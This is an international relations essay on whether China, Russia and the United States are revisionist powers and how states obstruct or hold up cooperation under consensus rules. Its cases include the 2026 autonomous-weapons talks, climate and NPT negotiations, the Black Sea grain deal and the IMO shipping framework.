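Chan, Hu and He tried to avoid relying on votes alone by combining them with official statements and participation in institutions and agreements, comparing China and the United States over time. Their results went against the conventional view that China is revisionist and the United States is a status quo power. Chan, Feng and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to book length in *Contesting Revisionism*. According to the bookseller Akademika's summary, they conclude that dominant powers do not necessarily defend the international order and rising powers do not necessarily have an agenda to challenge it. They also distinguish "hard" revisionism, which relies on war and conquest, from "soft" revisionism, which works by changing institutions, and expect to see mostly soft revisionism.

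The comparison is the book's strength, because it removes the double standard. But governments can make official statements without acting on them, and counting agreements gives a minor convention the same weight as a major one. The book also appeared before Donald Trump's second term and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which weakens the expectation that hard revisionism is largely over.

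Other researchers have looked at behavior that governments have less reason to stage. According to PoliSciData's description of their study, Kastner and Saunders recorded the foreign trips of China's top leaders from 1998 to 2008. They first set out how the travel of a revisionist challenger's leaders should differ from that of a status quo power's, and found that the actual pattern fitted the status quo power better. But the data end four years before Xi Jinping took over the party leadership.

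Territorial claims support a similar conclusion over a longer period. The Loop's *China may be challenging the US-led international order* follows Natalizia and Termine's *Tracing the modes of China's revisionism in the Indo-Pacific* (2020) in comparing China with Japan before 1941. Japan made 13 completely new territorial demands, while China since the Cold War has kept to places it already claimed. Counting new claims is a fair test of whether ambitions are growing, but it treats a dormant claim the same as one backed by a fleet, and China has pressed its old claims with increasing vigour.

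### More power or different rules

Part of the disagreement is about what a revisionist wants to revise. Cooley and colleagues separate the balance of military power from the rest of the order, such as its rules, institutions and distribution of prestige. A state can be content with both, only the first, only the second, or neither, which gives four types.

| | Accepts the rules and institutions | Wants different rules and institutions |
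|---|---|---|
| Accepts the balance of military power | Status quo | Reformist |
| Wants a different balance of military power | Positionalist | Revolutionary |

A positionalist state might arm because it fears a stronger neighbour, with no complaint about trade law or the World Health Organization. It might also arm to defend the existing rules against others. A reformist state may have all the military power it wants but object to the rules because they hurt a domestic industry or because a new government opposes them on principle. Cooley and colleagues treat the four types as the corners of a space and expect real states to lie between them.

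The scheme can account for a dominant state that turns against its own order, which a single scale from satisfied to dissatisfied can hardly do. It places the United States under George W. Bush nearer the reformist corner, because the country wanted to keep its military lead but loosen the rules on the use of force. On this reading, the European governments that opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq were defending the status quo against the United States and had no wish to reduce American military power.

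Seizing territory is harder to classify, because whether it challenges the international order depends on the rules of the time. In early modern Europe, a prince could seize a province without violating the accepted order. Since 1945, annexation has broken one of the order's main rules, so Cooley and colleagues count Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea as opposition to the order as well as a bid for territory. They leave open why Russia came to oppose the order. It may have wanted security and come to see the Western-led order as the obstacle. Or it may have wanted status, concluded that American dominance stood in the way, and only then set out to change the balance of power.

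This distinction narrows the set of states that might obstruct cooperation on shared problems. It excludes a purely positionalist state, unless solving the problem would also make that state's rival militarily stronger. The strong form of the obstruction claim applies only to a reformist or revolutionary state whose complaint extends to the institution that would get credit for the solution.

### China and Russia

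The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predators on the Frontier* (2016) argues that Russia and China are both revisionist. It says they use a strategy of "probing", combining assertive diplomacy with small, bold military moves to test how far Washington will protect its exposed allies, and that their goal is to rearrange the global security order. Later events have supported the argument for Russia. Kahler calls Russia's 2014 and 2022 invasions of Ukraine overt violations of the rule of territorial integrity. He adds that China has pursued its claims in the South China Sea despite legal rebukes and has supported Russia's war economically.

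The best reply is that nearly all of this evidence concerns land, sea and neighbours. It shows what the two governments will do to control their surroundings, but not how they regard the institutions that deal with disease or financial crises. For China, the evidence from those institutions counts partly against the revisionist label. The Strategist's *The US and China* describes Beijing as loving the status quo and liking how it is changing.

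In 2014 the American scholar G. John Ikenberry took a middle position, calling China and Russia "part-time spoilers at best". He was answering Walter Russell Mead, who saw China, Iran and Russia as a coalition bent on undoing the post-Cold War settlement. Ikenberry argued that China and Russia resist American leadership mainly when it confronts them near home, and that they are too deeply integrated into the world economy and its institutions to want to bring down the international order.

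For Russia, the second half of that argument now looks weak. Its government went to war in 2022, and the country lost much of its trade with Europe and access to roughly $300 billion of central bank reserves. Integration made the war expensive but did not prevent it. The first half has held up better, since Russia took those losses in a war for control of a neighbour.

Kahler's older conclusion that Brazil, China and India were moderate reformers faces a different objection, which is that they may have acted moderately because they lacked the means to do otherwise, not because their aims were moderate. In the same study, Kahler noted that economic weight does not automatically bring bargaining power, that domestic politics constrained these governments, and that the established powers had kept their influence by delaying and co-opting them. China has since gained far more means than Brazil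 or India, so its conduct should show which explanation is right. The mixed record that Johnston found in 2019 counts against unlimited aims, but it is compatible with a government that demands more as it becomes able to.

### The United States

The argument that the United States is itself revisionist predates Donald Trump's presidency. Mastro points out that it was revisionist after the Second World War, when it set up the institutions that other states are now accused of threatening. Ikenberry, whom Cooley and colleagues quote, called the Bush administration's strategy revisionist in 2002. A submission published by the UK Parliament goes further, arguing that the West has challenged the rules more than any rising power since 1990. It cites the attack on Serbia in 1999 and the invasion of Iraq, neither of which the Security Council had authorised, and the intervention in Libya in 2011,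 which exceeded its mandate.

Those who see the United States as a status quo power can argue that breaking a rule differs from wanting to abolish it. A government may violate the ban on force and still prefer that everyone else obey it. This is a good defence of US conduct in 1999, but it is weaker for 2003, when the Bush administration claimed a general right to strike first. China could make the same argument about the South China Sea, and analysts who accept it for one country should accept it for the other. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, attributes the assumption that the United States is a status quo power to bias in a US-centred field.

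The events of 2025 and 2026 strengthened the argument. Trump ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. In September 2025 CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* described an unprecedented financial and political pullback by the United States from the organisation it founded and hosts. Kahler adds that Trump threatened to take over Greenland, mused about seizing the Panama Canal and twice attacked Iran without United Nations support. A state that threatens an ally's territory is hard to describe as a status quo power under any definition.

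One reply is that the second Trump administration has no alternative international order in mind. IGCC's *Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN* argues that earlier unilateralist administrations had guiding principles, whereas this one wants material gains, deals and public success, and may not hold to one position for long. But the US government is powerful enough to change the order substantially by treating each rule as negotiable, and it may want that freedom. The reply is more convincing as a prediction about cooperation, because a government that wants deals will say what it wants in return for contributing.

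Another reply attributes revisionism to the president rather than the country. The Strategist wrote early in Trump's first term that the United States was the essential status quo power under a revisionist president. That is reasonable if the same distinction is applied to other countries. Kahler explains the conduct of all three great powers largely by their leaders, who have centralised foreign policy and surrounded themselves with loyalists. On that view, the label applies to a particular government at a particular time, and a finding about China in 2003 or the United States in 2015 is weak evidence about either country in 2026.

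### Which uses can support a causal claim

The revisionist label can help explain a refusal to cooperate if researchers apply it to a specific government, a specific period and the part of the international order that the government wants to change, and if solving the shared problem would strengthen that part. Russia since 2014 meets the first condition, because evidence unrelated to climate or health talks indicates that it wants to change the European security order. To distinguish a revisionist's motives from an oil exporter's, a researcher could then compare Russia's resistance to agreements that strengthen that order with its resistance to equally burdensome agreements that do not.

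The same test works for the other two powers when applied to different parts of the international order. For China, human rights and maritime law are better test cases than trade, where it has more to preserve. For the United States since 2025, the evidence suggests that it dislikes institutions that bind it, so the useful comparison is between schemes that would constrain American policy and equally expensive schemes that would not.

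## Blocking a negotiation from inside

When states negotiate a collective good under a consensus rule, one government can obstruct agreement from within the talks, without sabotage or threats. A conference makes many small decisions before it reaches the main one, and every state can veto each of them.

### A veto at every step

Delegates first adopt an agenda, since they cannot hold formal sessions without one. They decide whether observers, such as campaign groups and states outside the treaty, may attend and speak. They then negotiate a mandate, which sets out what later meetings must produce and by when, and finally they settle the wording of a report. An objection at any point delays every later step. UN conferences usually sit for two three-hour sessions a day, so a state that disputes the agenda throughout the first day of a five-day conference uses up six of the thirty hours before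 delegates discuss the subject of the conference.

Suppose the possible outcomes run from 0, no agreement, to 10, a strict treaty. Most states want an 8, but one will accept nothing above 2. A majority vote would produce something near 8, but under consensus nothing above 2 can pass. The majority could leave and make its own treaty, which would not bind the unwilling state. If the majority values that alternative at 1, the unwilling state can hold out for a text only slightly better than 1, and the majority will take it. The unwilling state can therefore keep the treaty weak without wrecking the conference, by conceding just enough to keep the others in the forum where it has a veto.

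Obstruction takes little effort. A government that prefers the status quo gains from every lost hour, and it needs no more diplomats than it would have sent anyway. It can present a procedural objection as a defence of the rules, which spares it from arguing against a popular aim. One objection is enough for all the opponents of an agreement, so the others can keep quiet and free-ride on the state that objects. Observers may then blame that state alone.

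### The weapons convention before 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The parties decide by consensus, which has not always prevented agreement. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind, and in 2003 they accepted binding duties to clear unexploded munitions after a war.

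They have made much less progress on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, although they have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reports that Russia blocked the start of negotiations in 2018. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2021), mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for the same result at the 2021 review conference. That conference agreed only to hold ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. Stop Killer Robots reports in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that Russian blocking used up more than a day of a three-day meeting in 2023.

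In September 2026 a group of government experts finished a report meant to prepare for the next review conference. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The seven wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*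 (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported a slower version with a 2028 deadline. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

Russia stopped the conference before it could discuss any of this. On the first morning it objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda. The Swiss president of the conference, Julian Thöni, halted proceedings before noon and was still looking for a solution six hours later, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report. Russia's delegate assured him of his country's "full, positive and constructive support".

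The dispute forced the president to cancel several formal meetings, and delegates negotiated behind closed doors for much of the week. So observers lost most of the access Russia had objected to, although nobody had ruled in Russia's favour. Some of the anger was directed at the president rather than Russia, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at him over the exclusion of several states that have not joined the convention.

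Meanwhile the text grew weaker. Løvold recorded the successive drafts:

| When | Wording on the table | What it would have committed states to |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Nothing yet, since every operative part was in dispute |
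| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mostly a restatement of existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Negotiations, with the legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Further work on a text of unknown content and force |

Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a treaty, so his verdicts deserve somewhat less weight. His account of the drafts is easier to trust because it is specific and matches what news agencies saw. The draft that Reuters quoted on Friday in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times) also put off binding rules and asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures".

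Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. At 2 a.m. the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The majority gave up both terms, and the conference ended shortly before 5 a.m.

### What the mandate leaves open

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). No text rules out a binding instrument, but each member can object to the group's draft, to its recommendation on legal force, and to the result when a later CCW meeting takes it up.

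The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate". Since then, states have gone from agreeing to work on "possible measures" to agreeing to work on "an instrument", and they now have a deadline. This is a modest gain for five years of diplomacy, but it is more than a state seeking total failure would have allowed.

The conference also had the routine duty of reviewing how the parties were applying the existing convention. Procedural disputes prevented this, which Nakamitsu regretted at a time when civilian casualties were growing. The objections to observers thus also harmed compliance with the old rules on mines and incendiary weapons, though this was hardly their main target.

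### Who else resisted

The firmest evidence on other governments is a vote taken a month earlier, in October 2026, when a committee of the General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations. 163 states voted in favour, and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The American vote was a change, since only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed a resolution on these weapons in December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

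Reuters also names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The Guardian adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as states that argued for a non-binding agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Машинальный ответ*, also describes Britain, Turkey, South Korea and Japan as sceptical, but does not mention France or Germany. The evidence that those two opposed binding rules is weaker. France proposed a mix of binding and non-binding measures, according to a Euronews report that the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV relayed in *Росія гальмує спробу ООН врегулювати питання «роботів-убивць»* (2026). In 2021 Germany joined a Swiss statement regretting that some countries misused the consensus rule, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported at the time. None of the six voted against the October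 resolution, although a state can vote for negotiations publicly and still be privately relieved when they fail to start.

China's position is less clear. The Guardian placed it, with Iran, among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, although both had just abstained on the resolution. Human Rights Watch listed China in 2021 among 40 countries that wanted new law, but "on use only", so a state could still develop and stockpile the weapons. These positions are compatible, because China can be open to a protocol without having promised to accept a strict one. While Russia was objecting, China never had to decide whether it would. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

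### Bad faith and bargaining

Diplomats who took part told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the negotiation deliberately and in bad faith, whereas the American delegates had looked for a way to reach consensus. If they are right, Russia behaved like the obstructer in the earlier model and the United States like the reluctant bargainer.

The record supports the contrast, at least on tactics. Washington made its own proposal, with a number of years and a legal form that others could bargain over. Russia fought over the agenda, and on Thursday it repeatedly demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to the main dispute. By Friday, only one delegation was still actively opposing the opening of negotiations, a diplomat told AFP (Diario Libre, *Se alarga la reunión de la ONU sobre "robots asesinos"*, 2026).

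However, the diplomats spoke anonymously, and many delegations had reasons to single out Russia. European governments are supporting Ukraine in its war against Russia, and allies of the United States may not want to criticise Washington. But Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador and a sponsor of the proposal, said that "nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries stood behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a partly automated digest of news reports. A European diplomat told the Guardian that nobody had shown political will to match the urgency of the problem.

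The Americans may have been able to bargain politely because Russia was going to refuse anyway. They had worked with the Russians to weaken the experts' report in September, and the final mandate gives both governments what they wanted. The more important question is therefore whether Washington would have agreed to binding rules without Russia in the way. Just Security's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons* reports that Russia stayed away from the expert group's week-long session in September 2020, its first absence, and that the usual divide appeared all the same. The United States and a few others held that existing law was mostly sufficient, while dozens of states wanted new rules. This is weak evidence that Russia was not the only obstacle to a treaty, because the session lasted just one week and some governments may have been unwilling to commit to anything that did not bind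 Russia.

Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told the conference that existing international law fully covers these weapons and needs no adaptation. He wanted states to agree on terminology first. Vadim Kozyulin, an expert at the ministry's diplomatic academy, told Kommersant that Moscow opposes premature prohibitions and fears that a ban on "killer robots" would catch highly automated systems already in service. The United States and Israel make similar arguments, with more stress on testing and on the circumstances in which an army uses a weapon. These are serious reasons to resist a binding ban, but they do not explain why the European Union should be excluded from the talks. Campaigners' explanation was that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

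### An oil exporter in the climate talks

Saudi Arabia has used many of the same methods in the UN climate negotiations since the 1990s. Joanna Depledge, a British researcher who had worked for the UN climate secretariat, described its conduct in *Striving for No* (2008). Its delegates disputed agendas and held back work on emissions cuts until talks on compensating oil exporters moved forward. Oil exporters also resisted majority voting from the start. The parties never agreed on a voting rule, so they still rely on consensus.

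Disputes in climate talks can also be over a single verb. In December 2018, most governments wanted the climate conference in Katowice to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States would agree only to "note" it, and the passage was dropped.

Oil has long paid for most of the Saudi government's budget, so Saudi Arabia may well fit the earlier model's description of an oil exporter that loses more from other states' emissions cuts than it gains. But it is hardly a revisionist state, because it has prospered in the existing trading system and relied on American protection for decades. A satisfied state can obstruct negotiations for thirty years, so these tactics alone don't show that a state is revisionist.

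The pattern of Saudi objections is strong evidence of a commercial motive. Saudi negotiators resist language about phasing out fossil fuels but promote technologies that capture carbon dioxide, which would let oil sales continue. They object less to proposals that would protect the climate with less harm to oil sales. A government that wanted the climate institutions to fail would have no reason to prefer one successful method over another.

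Blocking an agenda can also be retaliation. A chair can sometimes overrule a lone objector, but the objector can then block the agenda of a later meeting. In Doha in December 2012, the conference president declared a climate decision adopted although Russia was trying to object. The decision reduced the value of spare emission allowances held by Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Six months later, the three countries refused to adopt the agenda of one of the negotiating bodies unless it discussed how the conference takes decisions, and the body lost its whole two-week session.

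### A paragraph about Ukraine

In August 2022, Russia blocked a joint declaration that the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had worked on for four weeks in New York. It refused to adopt the text on the last day because of what it called "political" passages, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Adoption at UN of Nuclear Disarmament Text* (2022). The draft expressed concern about military activity around Ukraine's nuclear power plants, including the one at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian troops had occupied since March.

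Russia has little reason to want the treaty itself to fail. It is one of the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and new nuclear powers near its borders would make it less safe. Its delegation said it objected to only a few paragraphs. The treaty stayed in force and inspections continued without the declaration, so Russia could protect itself from criticism without losing the treaty's benefits. Unlike the objector in the Saudi case, Russia still had an interest in the problem being solved.

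The passages on Ukraine did concern the part of the international order that Russia is trying to change. A declaration by nearly all the world's governments would have somewhat strengthened the rule against seizing territory. A revisionist state would want to prevent that, but so would any government that wished to avoid embarrassment. At the previous review, in 2015, the United States, together with Britain and Canada, blocked the declaration over a plan, opposed by Israel, for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The order's founders therefore also block reviews to shield themselves or an ally.

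### Reading motive from conduct

A blocking state is easier to understand when its objections stay the same. In New York, Russia objected to particular paragraphs and, by its own account, could have accepted the rest. In Geneva it resisted a protocol, and once the protocol was dropped, it resisted the verb and the mention of prohibitions. Its changing objections in Geneva suggest that Russia wanted the weakest text it could get and that no single word was the obstacle.

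Russia did accept a text, though it could have refused "elaborate" as easily as "negotiate" if it had wanted the talks to collapse. This counts against the strong form of the claim about revisionist states. But Russia also had a tactical reason to accept. A complete failure might have driven the majority to make a treaty elsewhere, as many states did for cluster munitions in 2008, and Russia would have had no veto over it. Its acceptance of the sentence at 3.30 in the morning is therefore consistent with either a mild dislike of new rules or a determination to prevent them.

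The United States and Israel also resisted binding rules, which is better evidence of Russia's motives. The most obvious thing the three states share is an arms industry that wants to develop autonomous weapons without restrictions. That interest can explain Russia's position without hostility to the American-led order, which cannot explain the American position. Such hostility may still have added to Russia's resistance, particularly to the European Union's presence. The date of Russia's first recorded block, 2018, does not show whether it did, because it falls after the annexation of Crimea but before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

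Only officials in Moscow knew whether the Russian delegate's lack of instructions was real or a bargaining tactic. But the majority could have tested one of Russia's stated reasons by offering an explicit exemption for weapons already in service. If Russia was mainly concerned about those weapons, the offer should have made it more willing to negotiate. If Russia had still refused, the majority would have known that this concern was not the main one, but not whether Russia wanted freedom to build new weapons or wanted the forum to fail.

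## Withholding cooperation to gain something else

Hold-up means extracting a concession by withholding cooperation that others need. A government may do this even if it wants the collective good itself. Many refusals to cooperate can be ended with a concession, and an offer to exempt existing weapons would have shown whether this was true of Russia's refusal in Geneva.

Hold-up works only if the others cannot easily do without the state's participation and the state can go without a deal for longer than they can. The state demands a concession, which may be unrelated to the problem under discussion. If the others grant it, cooperation resumes. If they refuse, the state either gives in once waiting becomes too harmful or stays out while the others look for a way to proceed without it.

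In the earlier four-state model, a free rider that thinks the others are desperate may turn down a payment of 3, which would cover its loss, and ask for 8. An outsider could easily mistake it for an obstructer. The size of the demand doesn't distinguish the two, because the obstructer with rs = 4 would also accept 8. Only a state that dislikes the order much more would refuse every payment the others would willingly make, short of giving up the order itself.

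A state's conduct during and after the dispute is better evidence of its aim. A state that withholds cooperation to gain something else has a reason to keep that cooperation easy to restart, since otherwise it has nothing to offer in return. A state that wants the effort to fail would rather make the damage permanent, or raise a new objection whenever the others resolve the old one. Other states may also refuse a demand they could meet if they expect that conceding once will invite another.

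### When China contributes and when it names a price

China has helped build some international arrangements, free-ridden on others and threatened to undermine a few. In *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016) argue that China's situation on each issue helps explain this inconsistency, which theories about its inherent disposition do not fully explain. They developed the argument in a book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018).

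Their theory has two main variables: how China's outside options, meaning what it can get without the arrangement, compare with those of the established powers, and whether those powers regard China's contribution as indispensable. When China's outside options are poor, it invests because it needs the arrangement to work. When they are good, China accepts the existing arrangement and free-rides if the established powers can manage without it, but withholds cooperation if they believe they cannot succeed without it.

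Kastner, Pearson and Rector describe China's course in Central Asia as a move from accepting to investing. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, China gained three new neighbours in the region and worried that separatists from Xinjiang would find refuge there. It could not police those countries itself, so it had no good alternative to working with their governments. In 2001 it founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with Russia and four Central Asian states, and it hosts the secretariat in Beijing. The theory explains why China put its effort into this region in particular, though a state that opposes Western leadership might also found such a body.

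The book also covers climate negotiations, where the same two variables suggest a different reading of Copenhagen from Schweller's. By 2009 China was the world's largest emitter, so a treaty without it would have achieved little, and its economy could keep growing without a treaty. Kastner and colleagues expect hold-up under these conditions. The Paris Agreement of 2015, which China joined, let each government choose its own target. This looks like a concession to secure China's cooperation, but China may simply have come to want more climate action, since by then it had a large solar industry and a public angry about smog.

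Like the revisionist label, the theory becomes circular if an analyst infers that a state had good outside options from its refusal to cooperate, because those options are meant to explain the refusal. Independent evidence of the options could come from trade figures or from the alternatives officials discussed beforehand. The two variables are not specific to China or to rising powers, so they should apply equally to the United States.

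### Why states that want a deal can stall for years

Oye's deadlock occurs only when there is no deal that both sides prefer to having none. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that a long stall can also happen when both sides prefer either of two deals to no deal but disagree about which one to sign. Each holds out, hoping the other will concede first.

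In his model, an agreement produces benefits worth 1 a year for two states to divide. Let g be the difference between a state's share under the deal it prefers and its share under the other one, let h₁ and h₂ be what each state loses every year without an agreement, and let d be the annual rate at which both discount future benefits. If neither concedes at once, the average wait is

T = g / [d(1 + h₁ + h₂ − g)]

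Suppose each state wants a 60–40 split in its own favour, so that g is 0.2, and each loses 0.1 a year while they argue. They take two years on average to agree if they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and ten years if they care more about the future and discount it at 2 per cent.

Earlier writers, including Axelrod, thought patience helped cooperation, because a state that values future benefits will not cheat and lose them. Fearon accepts this but adds that a better share is worth far more to a state that expects to receive it for decades. Such a state also loses relatively little by waiting another year. A durable agreement is therefore easier to enforce but harder to reach.

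States that don't think a deal can be enforced have no reason to bargain seriously over it. They can hold out indefinitely, or sign at once and ignore the terms. Hard bargaining can therefore be a sign that governments expect to be bound, and a quick signature is poor evidence that a government intends to comply.

Fearon regards the state that loses less without an agreement as the more powerful one. Such a state is less willing to abide by a deal that favours its partner, so deals may last only if they favour the stronger state. A poor country already losing land to the sea is weaker in this sense, because it loses more without an agreement.

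The model's main limitation is that it allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise between them. Fearon replies that a new offer may be hard to make, because a leader must first win over ministries and interest groups at home. An observer also can't use the model to distinguish a deadlock from a standoff in which two states willing to make a deal each wait for the other to concede. The two look much alike until one state gives in.

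### Taiwan as the price

On 5 August 2022 China suspended its climate talks with the United States, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan. It cancelled or suspended seven other channels that day, including military contacts and cooperation against drug trafficking. China demanded that the United States respect its claim to the island. A year earlier, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had warned the American climate envoy that climate cooperation could not survive if the wider relationship was poor.

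The suspension lasted just over three months. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks when they met in Bali on 14 November, although the United States had not changed its policy on Taiwan. Pelosi's visit was over before China suspended the talks, so the suspension could at most deter the next visit. Her successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei, but the missiles that China fired around the island in August 2022 probably influenced that choice more than the lost climate meetings did.

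China gave up little, since it suspended talks with only one government, kept its own emissions targets, and attended the UN climate conference that November. A state that wanted climate cooperation to fail would probably not have restarted the talks in exchange for so little. The episode is therefore better evidence of linkage, in which a government makes cooperation on one issue depend on another, than of obstruction.

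The nuclear case lasted longer and is harder to interpret. American and Chinese officials held a rare meeting on arms control on 6 November 2023, and Washington then asked for another. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it would hold off on further talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). In the previous eight months the State Department had approved several arms packages for the island, including $360 million in drones and loitering munitions. China was willing to stay in touch if the United States respected its "core interests" and created the necessary conditions. The State Department answered that linking the two subjects increased the risk of an arms race.

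Taiwan may not have been the real obstacle. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) pointed to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks as a sign that Chinese leaders had other reasons for the suspension. China also had little to lose by staying away. According to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, an October 2026 CNN report carried by Scripps News, China has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 5,000 for the United States, and still refused any discussion that could limit its build-up. If that was also its position in 2024, ending the arms sales might have led to another meeting but not an agreement.

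Contacts resumed quietly in 2026, mostly alongside meetings of the five permanent members of the Security Council. One of CNN's sources said China first suggested reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Senior Chinese officials denied this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

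That morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were offering to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If he described the offer accurately, China's demand had changed from one about arms sales to one about warheads. The new demand at least concerns the subject of the talks, and China has long held that the two largest arsenals should shrink first. A demand so large could be an opening bid or a polite refusal. In Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat the demand about arms sales, which makes an opening bid slightly more likely.

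### Russia leaves the grain deal

In July 2022 Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the United Nations agreed on a safe route through the Black Sea for Ukrainian grain. Ships carried nearly 33 million tonnes along it in a year, which helped lower food prices in countries that had no part in the war. Russia had leverage because its navy could stop the ships, and it used the deal's frequent renewals to press for concessions.

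Russia left the Black Sea Grain Initiative on 17 July 2023. Its main demand was that its state agricultural bank, Rosselkhozbank, be reconnected to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. The UN had proposed connecting a subsidiary of the bank instead, but Russia rejected this. Russia also wanted spare parts for farm machinery, easier insurance for its cargoes, the release of fertiliser companies' frozen assets and the reopening of a pipeline that carried ammonia to Odesa. Its wheat exports were at record levels despite the obstacles it complained of.

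Russia's specific list of demands is typical of hold-up, and Putin promised to return to the grain deal once the others had met them. But within days Russia was bombing Ukrainian ports and grain stores, which made it harder to restart the deal. Russia had reasons to want the exports stopped altogether, since they financed its enemy and competed with its own wheat. A belligerent with no wish to overturn the international order would have had the same reasons.

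The threat failed because Ukraine no longer needed Russia's consent to export by sea. Ukraine drove Russian warships away from the western Black Sea with missiles and naval drones, then opened its own route along the coast in August 2023. By early 2024 it was exporting about as much as it had under the deal. Russia never received the bank connection, and the agreement never resumed.

### American threats over shipping

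Established powers can also use pressure to block a collective good. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft "net-zero framework" by 63 votes to 16. The framework would set a gradually tightening limit on emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded it. Shipping produces nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

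The United States walked out of the April session and warned of "reciprocal measures", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). Four cabinet members repeated the opposition in August, in the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025). On 10 October, a week before the planned adoption of the framework, Washington said it might close American ports to supporters' ships, restrict visas, and sanction officials who sponsored "activist-driven climate policies", among other measures (Shakil and Baertlein, 2025). On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year, and governments agreed by 57 votes to 49.

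This was not quite hold-up, because the United States has a small merchant fleet and the framework could have worked without its consent. Its power came from its ability to punish governments that voted yes. It also named no terms on which it would accept a carbon charge. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. By the end of the year it was offering a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas among the eligible fuels, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. This would let the talks succeed, but only without the part that supporters considered essential.

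Cost explains much of the American position, since the United States is a large producer of oil and gas. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and other oil producers also opposed the framework. But American officials also objected to who makes the rules, calling the framework an "unsanctioned global tax regime" and a "European-led neocolonial export". These objections could reflect a dislike of being bound by international institutions, or a wish for a grander reason to protect American oil companies. The voluntary scheme is consistent with either motive, because it would spare the oil industry a charge and leave the United States unbound.

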